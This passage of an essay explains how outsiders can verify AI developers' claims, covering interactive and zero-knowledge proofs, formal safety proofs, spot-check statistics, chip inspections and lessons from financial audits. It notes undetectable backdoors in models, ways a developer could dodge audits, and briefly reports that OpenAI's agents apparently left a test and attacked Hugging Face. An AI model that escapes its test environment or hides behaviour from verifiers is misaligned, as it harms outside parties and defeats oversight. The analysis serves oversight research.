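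Shamir built on the sum-check method, which came from work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Suppose the prover claims that no combination of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions satisfies all 400 logical conditions on a list. The prover and verifier first turn the conditions into a polynomial that equals 1 for any combination that satisfies them all and 0 for every other combination. The prover is then claiming that the polynomial's values add up to zero over all 2^100 combinations.

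The prover sends a shorter polynomial, in the first variable only, which it claims is the sum over the other 99. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. It then replaces the first variable with a random number and asks the prover to justify the new value in the same way, using the second variable. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and the verifier evaluates the original polynomial at a single point itself.

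A prover that started with a false total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so evaluating the false one at a random number almost always gives another false value. This continues each round until the verifier calculates the final value and finds the mismatch. If both sides do their arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number larger than 2^100, a false claim goes undetected less than once in 10^25 times. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) uses sum-check to verify matrix products in neural networks, including the rounding that follows them.

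These guarantees hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as it can't predict the verifier's random choices. But even an honest prover may need an enormous amount of computing power. In the example, the direct method would require it to add up the polynomial over about 10^30 combinations.

Shamir's theorem applies to some questions about neural networks. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that verifying networks that use limited-precision numbers is in PSPACE, under certain conditions on the number format. A developer could therefore prove, in principle, that no input makes such a network produce any of the outputs on a given list, although producing the proof might take more computing power than exists.

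A developer can't prove that a model is not dangerous, because "dangerous" has no formal definition. For example, nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those outputs that would help someone make a weapon. A developer can instead prove a related claim, such as that the training run stayed below a certain number of operations, but the model may still be dangerous. Testing can't fully replace a proof. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can have hidden behaviours that no efficient test will detect.

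### Short proofs of long calculations

A single false line can ruin an ordinary proof, so a careful reader has to read all of it. In 1992 Arora and several colleagues proved that a prover can rewrite any NP certificate in a longer form, called a probabilistically checkable proof. A verifier that reads only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits will then reject a false claim at least half the time, however long the proof is.

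The rewriting works by spreading the effects of any error throughout the proof. Ordinary records don't spread errors this way, so if one entry in a million is false, a verifier that reads twenty entries at random has only a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it.

The prover must not be able to alter the proof after learning which bits the verifier wants to see. Kilian solved this, also in 1992, by having the prover first send a cryptographic hash of the proof, a short fingerprint that no altered version could feasibly match. Micali then removed the need for the verifier to ask questions by deriving the random choice of bits from the fingerprint. The result is a succinct proof, a short file that anyone can check quickly. Unlike an interactive proof, which is sound against any prover, a succinct proof is sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography.

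Many succinct proofs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its weights and then prove that those weights produced the recorded answers to a test, without showing the weights to anyone. This would establish that the results are authentic, but the developer could still be selling a different model, or could have tested twenty versions and reported only the best.

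Early versions of these proofs required far too much work from the prover. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum reduced that work in *Delegating Computation* (2008), which considers a weak computer that hands a calculation to a powerful but untrusted one. For calculations that split well into parallel parts, as neural networks do, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input, and the prover's work is a manageable multiple of the work in the calculation itself.

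Proving a computation still takes far longer than running it. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang produced a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. Running a model of that size on one passage of text takes roughly a second on similar hardware, so the proof took something like a thousand times as long.

Proving how a model was trained is harder than proving what it does in use. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024), proving a single training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million weights. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps. Leading language models have many thousands of times more weights and process millions of words at each step, so proving a whole training run at that rate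 would be impractical for any developer. Newer systems such as *Maverick* aim to reduce the work of proving what a model does in use. Protocols for checking training transcripts, the records of a training run, mostly have the verifier rerun parts of the training instead.

The developer can also skip the proof unless somebody objects. Under *TAO*, a result stands until a challenger disputes it, and the two sides then narrow their disagreement to one operation, which takes little computation to check. This works only if someone other than the developer has the computing power to rerun the calculation and a reason to do it.

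### Checking what a model has learned

A developer might also want to prove how good a model is. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff consider a prover that trains a model and claims it is close to the best possible model of its type. A verifier can estimate the model's error rate to within about two percentage points by testing it on a few thousand random examples. The claim that no other model of that type would do much better is another claim of absence, and it is harder to confirm.

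They found one type of model for which the verifier needs only about the square root of the number of examples that training would take. Ignoring constants, that means 1,000 examples instead of a million. For another type, the prover has to choose the examples it learns from, while the verifier can use random ones. But they found a third type for which verifying takes almost as many examples as learning.

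The models in these theorems are mathematical functions much simpler than modern language models. The guarantee also assumes that the verifier's examples come from the same source as the cases that matter. A hospital could collect random scans to check a model that diagnoses cancer, but a regulator can't collect a random sample of the ways people will try to misuse a chatbot next year.

### Safety proofs that a computer can check

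*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers prove safety itself. A developer would supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A program would then produce a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification, or at least that its probability of failing to do so is below some limit. A regulator could check the proof by computer without knowing how the AI system worked.

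Engineers have written computer-checked proofs for conventional software. In 2009 an Australian team published one showing that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, while the proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

Proofs about neural networks are harder to find because nobody chose the weights one by one for a known purpose. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues looked for proofs of accuracy for tiny networks that resemble language models and pick the largest of a few numbers. The accuracy of such a network can be proved by running it on every possible input. Shorter proofs required understanding how the network worked, and they gave weaker guarantees when that understanding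 was poor. Running every input is infeasible for a real language model, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 prompts of ten words.

Many existing tools prove things about an idealised network with exact arithmetic, but the software that runs a network rounds its calculations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of the resulting safety proofs. Proving things about the software itself would avoid this problem, but the standard file formats for sharing networks leave out details that such a proof needs.

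Dickson made a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof about the physical world is only as good as its world model, and the threats people worry about most, such as an engineered pandemic, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model closely, with starting conditions that can't be measured precisely enough. Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal proofs much easier to produce in time to help.

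That last doubt has looked weaker since 2026, when AI systems began writing long formal proofs of research-level mathematics. The objection about world models is as strong as before, because a computer can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. Supporters reply that a cautious world model can allow for many possibilities at once, and that some uses of AI, such as balancing an electricity grid, are narrow enough to describe well. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed a £59 million programme along these lines. Proofs may be most useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as the test environment meant to confine it, because engineers can state exactly what that software must not allow.

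### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to put the burden of proof on a developer, since mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, most of them written by an unreleased AI model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Experts have to read the arguments for the other results to check them.

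OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the issues in an internal audit.

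Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones, which may be slow to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. A mathematician could easily spend longer than that reading one manuscript, so checking these papers may take longer than producing them did. If a developer could generate safety arguments as quickly, it could submit more than a regulator has time to check.

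A Lean proof removes most of the work of checking, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore verified the statement but not the user's original argument.

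They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper requires information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the nearest Lean version requires five and is therefore a weaker result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different method from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have produced two separate proofs. If so, mathematicians can rely on the theorem in the Lean code, but they still have to check the paper's argument in the usual way.

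The same gap appeared on 26 October, when OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how long any method must take to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper, although Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the weaker bound would still disprove the conjecture. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper acknowledges using AI models, rather than a mechanical check, to compare its Lean proof with the printed one. These were other copies of the models that had written the proof, so they might well have the same blind spots.

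## How much a random spot check can catch

Most of the evidence a developer hands over consists of ordinary records, such as chip logs, test transcripts and training data. A verifier can find a false entry only by checking that entry, and a verifier without the staff to check every entry has to choose some at random.

### How many items to check

Suppose a fraction q of the items on a list is false. A randomly drawn item is genuine with probability 1 − q, and n independently drawn items are all genuine with probability (1 − q)^n. The verifier therefore draws at least one false item with probability:

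1 − (1 − q)^n

If 1% of the items are false, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 2,995 checks. In both cases the sample contains about three false items on average.

The length of the list hardly matters. Each draw has the same chance of hitting a false item whether the list has a million entries or a billion, so 299 checks are enough for either. On a list of only 1,000, the verifier needs slightly fewer, 258, because each genuine item it sets aside raises the share of false items among the rest.

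This helps the verifier when a developer must falsify a fixed share of its records to hide a violation, but hurts when a fixed number of false items is enough. Catching at least one of 50 false items with 95% probability takes about 57 random checks on a list of 1,000, but about 58,000 on a list of a million. A developer could therefore make false items harder to find by padding its files with genuine but trivial records. If only one item in a million is false, checking 1% of the list has a 1% chance of finding it.

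The verifier also has to recognise a false item after drawing it. If it does so only half the time, it needs 598 checks instead of 299. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for checking that scientists carried out the training they report, tested the formula on partly fabricated training runs. The verifier repeated ten random segments of each run. The formula predicted that at most 35% of runs would pass with 10% of their segments fabricated, 3% with 30% and 0.1% with 50%. The measured rates were 31–49%, 2–4% and 0%. In 21 of the 22 passes that were traced, the draw had missed every fabricated segment. But the fabricated segments were obvious to anyone who repeated them, because the forger had left the model's weights unchanged across each one.

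### Why the developer has to commit first

The formula assumes that the developer can neither predict which items the verifier will draw nor change its records afterwards. Freivalds' check likewise requires the developer to hand over the matrix C before the verifier picks a random column.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a way to run a random spot check without showing anyone the whole dataset. The developer computes a fingerprint of each item, mixed with a secret random number so that outsiders can't guess the contents, and registers the signed list with several independent servers. A network of computers that neither side controls publishes a new random number every three seconds. A number generated after the developer registers its list determines which items the developer must reveal. Anyone can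 repeat the selection, and a selected item that the developer can't produce counts as a failure. A laptop computed the fingerprints for 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds.

A developer could still cheat by registering several versions of the same list and showing only the luckiest draw. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and each draw samples 10% of the list. A single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but if the developer secretly makes five draws, at least one misses them all 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by having the verifier choose a name for the audit beforehand. Servers reject a second list under that name, and the verifier checks with them afterwards whether the developer abandoned an earlier draw. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest and the developer can't start again under another identity.

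A domestic regulator could skip most of this by collecting the fingerprints itself and then rolling dice to choose what to check. The servers and public random numbers are useful when others must also trust the result, such as treaty members who suspect the inspectorate of favouring one side.

### What a clean test shows

The same formula gives a limit on what a verifier can conclude when it finds nothing wrong. Suppose a model goes through n test conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

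p = 3 / n

If n random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). After 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A model that answers ten million requests a day could stay within that bound and still fail 10,000 times a day.

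Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If a person needed a minute to judge each answer, this would take about 28 years of full-time work. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million trials in total. Like the guarantees for learned models, the bound holds only for cases that resemble the trials, so it may not cover deliberate misuse.

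### How many chips to inspect

Shavit applied this arithmetic to AI chips. In his scheme, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint, or snapshot, of the part of a model it holds, and one snapshot from a forbidden training run is enough to expose the run. To catch a large run, a verifier has to inspect s chips in every monitoring period, where:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × (Tm / T)

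- p is the probability of detection the verifier wants.
- H is the number of calculations that makes a training run "large".
- a is the number of calculations one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

A run of H calculations over T days needs at least H / (a × T) chips, and dividing by C gives the share of the developer's chips that took part. Each of these chips has saved at least one snapshot during the period with probability 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying this probability by the share that took part gives the share of chips that would incriminate the developer, which is used as q. Solving the detection formula for n gives the two logarithms. The last factor accounts for spreading the inspections over the whole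 run.

In Shavit's example, a developer owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly uses some of them for a year-long run of about 10^25 calculations. The run needs 314 chips, or 0.314% of the total. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, 95% of the chips in the run hold at least one. The verifier then needs 771 inspections a year, or about 63 per period, for a 90% chance of catching the run. If chips saved a snapshot only every hundred days, the verifier would need about 2,800 inspections a year.

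The developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because the verifier then gets more chances to find each chip. According to Shavit, this raises the developer's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H calculations, because snapshots from the first H could come from a permitted run. A verifier can allow for this by halving H, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

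Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could catch a run of this size in a world with ten million chips. This assumes that each chip is three times as fast as an H100 and that each inspector examines 1,000 chips a year, for a total of about 232,000 inspections a year. Sampling the world's chips as if they all belonged to one developer can also catch a run that is spread across firms that each lend a few chips.

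The formula depends on a × C, the chips' total computing capacity, so it can be updated without knowing the exact number of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which would bring the total to about 52 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 calculations.

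| World's computing capacity | Inspections a year for a 10^25 run | Inspections a year for a 5 × 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's assumption (30 million H100s) | 232,000 | 4,600 |
| End of 2025 (20 million H100s) | 153,000 | 3,100 |
| End of 2026, projected (52 million H100s) | 397,000 | 7,900 |

The last two rows keep Shavit's other assumptions, including a year-long run and a 90% chance of detection. They also assume that each chip's performance relative to the H100 is the same in the 16-bit arithmetic Shavit used as in the 8-bit arithmetic behind the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Most of those estimates have a range of about a factor of two, and so do these results.

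At 1,000 chips per inspector, catching a 10^25 run anywhere would now take about 400 inspectors, while catching one the size of Grok 4's would take eight. The figure of 400 will keep rising if the threshold stays at 10^25. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, report a projection of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, finding a 10^25 run among them would take about 1.5 million inspections a year. A threshold that rose with the largest runs would be much easier to enforce, because the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the world's computing capacity.

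Checking one company takes less work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. By the formula, inspectors would need about 13,300 inspections a year to catch a hidden 10^25 run among them, and about 270 to catch a 5 × 10^26 run. OpenAI rents nearly all of this hardware, so the inspectors would have to visit Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. All these figures depend on chips saving reliable snapshots, but many existing chips lack the security features to do so.

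### When cheating stops paying

A verifier may not need a 90% chance of detection. Suppose a developer gains G if it cheats and escapes, and loses R if the verifier catches it. With a detection probability of p, its expected profit from cheating is (1 − p) × G − p × R, so cheating doesn't pay when:

p × (G + R) ≥ G

To deter cheating, the probability of detection times the full penalty (the lost gain plus a further penalty, R) has to be at least as large as the gain. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that R must be 9 times the gain if the verifier catches cheating 10% of the time, and 19 times the gain if it catches 5%. If the developer can make five hidden draws and keep the best, a 10% chance of detection falls to 1 in 100,000, and R would have to be 99,999 times the gain. No realistic fine could be that large, so preventing repeated draws matters more than raising penalties.

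Sometimes a developer keeps its gain even after it is caught, for instance if it has already used the model to win customers. To deter cheating, the expected penalty, p × R, must then exceed the gain, G, by itself. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion. With a 10% chance of detection, that fine would deter only cheating worth less than $150 million, which is small compared with the cost of a leading model.

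Losing customers' trust may hurt a company more than the fine. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a system that lets customers check how a company has trained and run a model for them. If 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation are false, a customer who checks ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. The paper argues that this is a powerful deterrent because a single discovery destroys trust permanently. That is plausible if customers can easily leave, but less so if no other company sells a model good enough for their work.

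These odds can deter the covert adversary that Shavit assumes. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) introduced the idea. Cryptographic methods usually aim to make the chance of successful cheating negligible, but methods that provide only a fixed chance of detection, such as 50%, are often much more efficient. The assumption fails for a developer that expects to be beyond punishment by the time anyone catches it. A state that thought a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage might accept a 90% chance of discovery, if discovery came after the model was finished.

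The developer and verifier also respond to each other, and economists model this with inspection games. Suppose an inspection costs the verifier $500,000 and always finds a violation if there is one, and finding one is worth $50 million to it. If the developer never cheated, the verifier would stop inspecting, and the developer would start cheating. If the developer always cheated, the verifier would always inspect, and the developer would stop. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. The verifier inspects with probability G / (G + R), where G is what the developer gains by cheating undetected and R is what it loses if caught. This leaves the developer indifferent between cheating and complying. The developer cheats 1% of the time, which makes the expected value of an inspection equal to its $500,000 cost.

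Doubling the penalty in this game doesn't reduce cheating. The verifier inspects less often, and the developer still cheats 1% of the time. Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). The verifier can do better by committing to an inspection rate in advance, as Maschler showed in 1966. If inspecting 10% of the time would leave the developer indifferent between cheating and complying, announcing a rate of 11% and keeping to it makes complying the better choice for the developer. The verifier will then be tempted to skip inspections because it expects to find nothing, so the rate works best when a law or treaty fixes it.

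*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyses another problem for inspectors with a limited budget. Suppose a verifier has one inspection to use over two months, and a developer wants to break the rule once. If the developer sees the inspection happen in the first month, it can safely cheat in the second. If catching a violation is as good for the verifier as missing one is bad, the verifier should inspect in the first month with a probability of only one third, and otherwise save the inspection for the second. The verifier can avoid some of this difficulty by making sure it can reinspect a site at any time.

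### What random checks miss

A small random check will probably miss a violation that needs only one false item. One file of exploit code or one deleted test result may matter more than thousands of minor errors, and a verifier that wants a 95% chance of finding it has to examine 95% of the list. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, accept that any method that uses much less compute than repeating the whole training run will almost certainly miss a false account that differs from the truth in only a few pieces of data. They apply a test that needs little compute to every segment of the run and repeat the training for only a few segments. *Trusting What You Cannot See* likewise suggests that customers worried about poisoned data check the input to every training step, instead of sampling all kinds of computation equally.

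Correlated records can make a sample much less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a developer keeps 10,000 log entries in 100 folders of 100 entries each, and has falsified one whole folder. A verifier that draws 299 entries from all the folders will probably find a false one. If it saves time by picking three folders and reading all 300 entries in them, its chance of finding one is only 3%. Similarly, a tester might run 30 prompts 100 times each and see no failures in 3,000 results. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the failure rate could still be about 10%.

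The checks can also all fail for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance that the verifier's software can't recognise a certain kind of forgery, the verifier has at most a 90% chance of catching that forgery, however many items it examines.

Spot checks also turn up honest mistakes. If 0.5% of an honest developer's records contain errors, a sample of 299 will include at least one error about 78% of the time. The verifier therefore can't treat every error as proof of cheating. It has to investigate the errors it finds and decide which are large enough to matter, which financial auditors call assessing materiality.

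A random spot check can't catch an item missing from the list it samples, such as a withheld training file or an undeclared data centre. Karamuk and colleagues note that their procedure shows only the quality of the items the developer committed to, and that in elections a separate audit checks for missing ballots.

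## What financial auditing offers and how it fails

A company's accounts pose many of the same problems for an auditor as an AI developer's records. They contain too many entries to check each one, honest mistakes are common, and the entry that matters most may be missing. Financial auditors have worked on these problems for more than a century, and American lawmakers are now using their profession as a model for AI auditing.

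### How an audit works

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and with each figure they make claims, which auditors call assertions, that the auditor has to test. If the accounts list $40 million of goods in a warehouse, the managers are asserting that the goods exist, that the company owns them, that they are worth $40 million and that nothing is missing from the list. An auditor who counts the goods has tested whether they exist, but not whether they are worth $40 million.

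The auditor usually begins with the company's controls, the routines that should prevent or catch mistakes. If a second manager has to approve every large payment, the auditor can check whether that happened for a few dozen payments. The auditor then samples transactions and compares them with invoices, contracts and bank statements. The auditor also confirms some figures by writing to outsiders, asking a bank how much money the company holds there or a customer how much it owes. Replies to these requests, called confirmations, should go straight to the auditor so that the company can't alter them.

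Auditors can also look for missing entries. They normally confirm that recorded sales are real by tracing them from the accounts to the deliveries. To find unrecorded sales, they work in the other direction, starting from the warehouse's delivery notes and looking for each one in the accounts. An AI verifier could similarly start from a cloud company's bills and check that the developer has records of the work behind each one.

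### The audit risk model

Auditors decide how much testing to do with a simple formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- AR, audit risk, is the chance that a serious misstatement gets into the accounts and the auditor misses it.
- IR, inherent risk, is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if the company had no controls.
- CR, control risk, is the chance that the company's controls would fail to stop it.
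- DR, detection risk, is the chance that the auditor's own tests would miss it.

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, assumes an inherent risk of 100%, and judges that the controls would catch half of all serious misstatements. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10%. If 1% of the items in the accounts were false, the auditor would need to check about 230 items at random to reach that level. If the controls caught nothing, the auditor would need to check 299.

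With an audit risk of 5%, more than 5% of approved accounts can be wrong. Out of 100 companies like this one, 50 would have a serious misstatement despite their controls. The auditor would find 45 of these and approve the other five, along with the 50 correct sets of accounts. Five of the 55 approved sets, or 9%, would be wrong.

The numbers are also less precise than they look, since auditors mostly rate the risks as low, medium or high by judgment. And the formula works badly when managers are dishonest, because they can override the controls and forge the documents the auditor will look at. Control risk is then 100%, and if the auditor's tests would miss 60% of the forgeries, audit risk is 60% instead of 5%. An AI developer might have a control that automatically logs every safety test, but a verifier could rely on it only if the developer's managers couldn't switch it off.

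### Errors that matter and errors that don't

An error is material if it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb sets the limit at 5% of a company's profit before tax, so a company that earned $200 million before tax could have errors of up to $10 million in total. But in 1999 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, warned that an error of any size might be material if it made a loss look like a profit or hid an illegal payment.

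AI auditors have no common unit like the dollar for adding up errors. A missing 1% of the training data could be duplicate web pages or the only files about nerve agents. An auditor could instead ask whether correcting an error might change the conclusion, for example by moving a model's test score over a limit.

An auditor who approves accounts gives "reasonable assurance" that they contain no material misstatement. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and it covers fraud as well as error. In practice auditors are better at finding errors, because nobody has tried to hide them. At HealthSouth, an American hospital company that inflated its profits by about $2.7 billion, staff knew that the auditors didn't examine equipment purchases below $5,000, so they kept their false entries under that amount.

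Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Auditors exposed about 10% of them, and employees about 17%. These figures leave out frauds that audits deterred, so they understate what audits achieve.

### What makes accounts checkable

Accountants record every transaction twice. A company that invents a $1 million sale also has to invent $1 million in cash or a customer who owes the money, and the auditor can look for either. Similarly, the hours a developer's chips spend on training, testing, serving customers and standing idle have to add up to the total, so a secret training run requires a false entry somewhere else. Test results do not have to add up to a total, so a developer can delete a bad one without creating a discrepancy, unless another log recorded the computing time the test used.

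Accountants also work to agreed standards, so two of them should put roughly the same value on the same lease. AI testers have no such standards for how many attempts to give a model or how much help it may have, so two competent testers can report very different abilities for the same model. In September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The letter is mainly about evaluators' conduct. It urges companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

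Finally, a company's banks, customers and suppliers keep their own records, and their interests often conflict with the company's. A supplier, for example, is unlikely to agree that it is owed less than it is. AI developers also deal with outsiders who keep records, such as cloud companies, electricity suppliers and sellers of data. But some of these outsiders have a stake in the developer's success. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

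Many of the events a verifier cares about happen in tests on the developer's own computers, so no outsider has a record of them. The July attack on Hugging Face was an exception because the agents left the test and reached another company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

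Financial auditors can also check some claims against later events. If a company records in December that a customer owes it money, auditors can usually see by spring whether the customer has paid. There may never be such a clear test of a claim that a model is safe.

### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, a Texas energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it treated as independent. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by $586 million, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had known about some of the problems. Andersen had proposed $51 million of corrections to the 1997 accounts, but Enron refused to make them. Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Enron's profit that year was only $105 million, but Andersen treated the $51 million as immaterial by comparing it with what Enron earned in more typical years.

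Andersen stood to lose a lot of money by being strict with Enron. It earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other work outside the audit. In February 2001 its partners discussed dropping Enron as a client, noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. Andersen's staff later destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients had left and the firm had collapsed.

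Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work, but companies still pay their own auditors.

Wirecard, a German payments company, deceived its auditor, EY, with false evidence. It claimed to have €1.9 billion in bank accounts in the Philippines. Double entry helps explain why it needed to claim so much cash, since its invented profits had to appear somewhere as money. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly to confirm Wirecard's claim that it kept up to €1 billion there. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

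In 2020 EY tried to confirm the Philippine balances, and both banks replied that Wirecard was not a client and that the documents were false. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. Confirmation worked once EY's request reached the real banks. An AI verifier could make EY's earlier mistake by accepting the developer's copy of a cloud company's log instead of asking the cloud company for it.

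Less dramatic failures are common, even though auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards and its own inspector, the PCAOB. In 2024 the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it inspected, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was 20%. These rates are probably higher than the average for all audits, because the PCAOB picks many audits to inspect because of their risk. Accounts can also be correct even when the audit was poor.

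### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Scandals suggest that auditors go easy on clients who pay them, but can't show how much the payment matters. An experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, gives better evidence. Many industrial plants there have to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants.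 In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the improvement.

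Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy in AI auditing. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. An AI auditor's tests can be rerun in the same way, but a judgment that a model's risks are acceptable has no correct reading to compare it with. Random assignment also works less well with a handful of developers than with hundreds of plants, because the same auditor will soon be assigned to the same developer again.

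### Who hires the AI auditors

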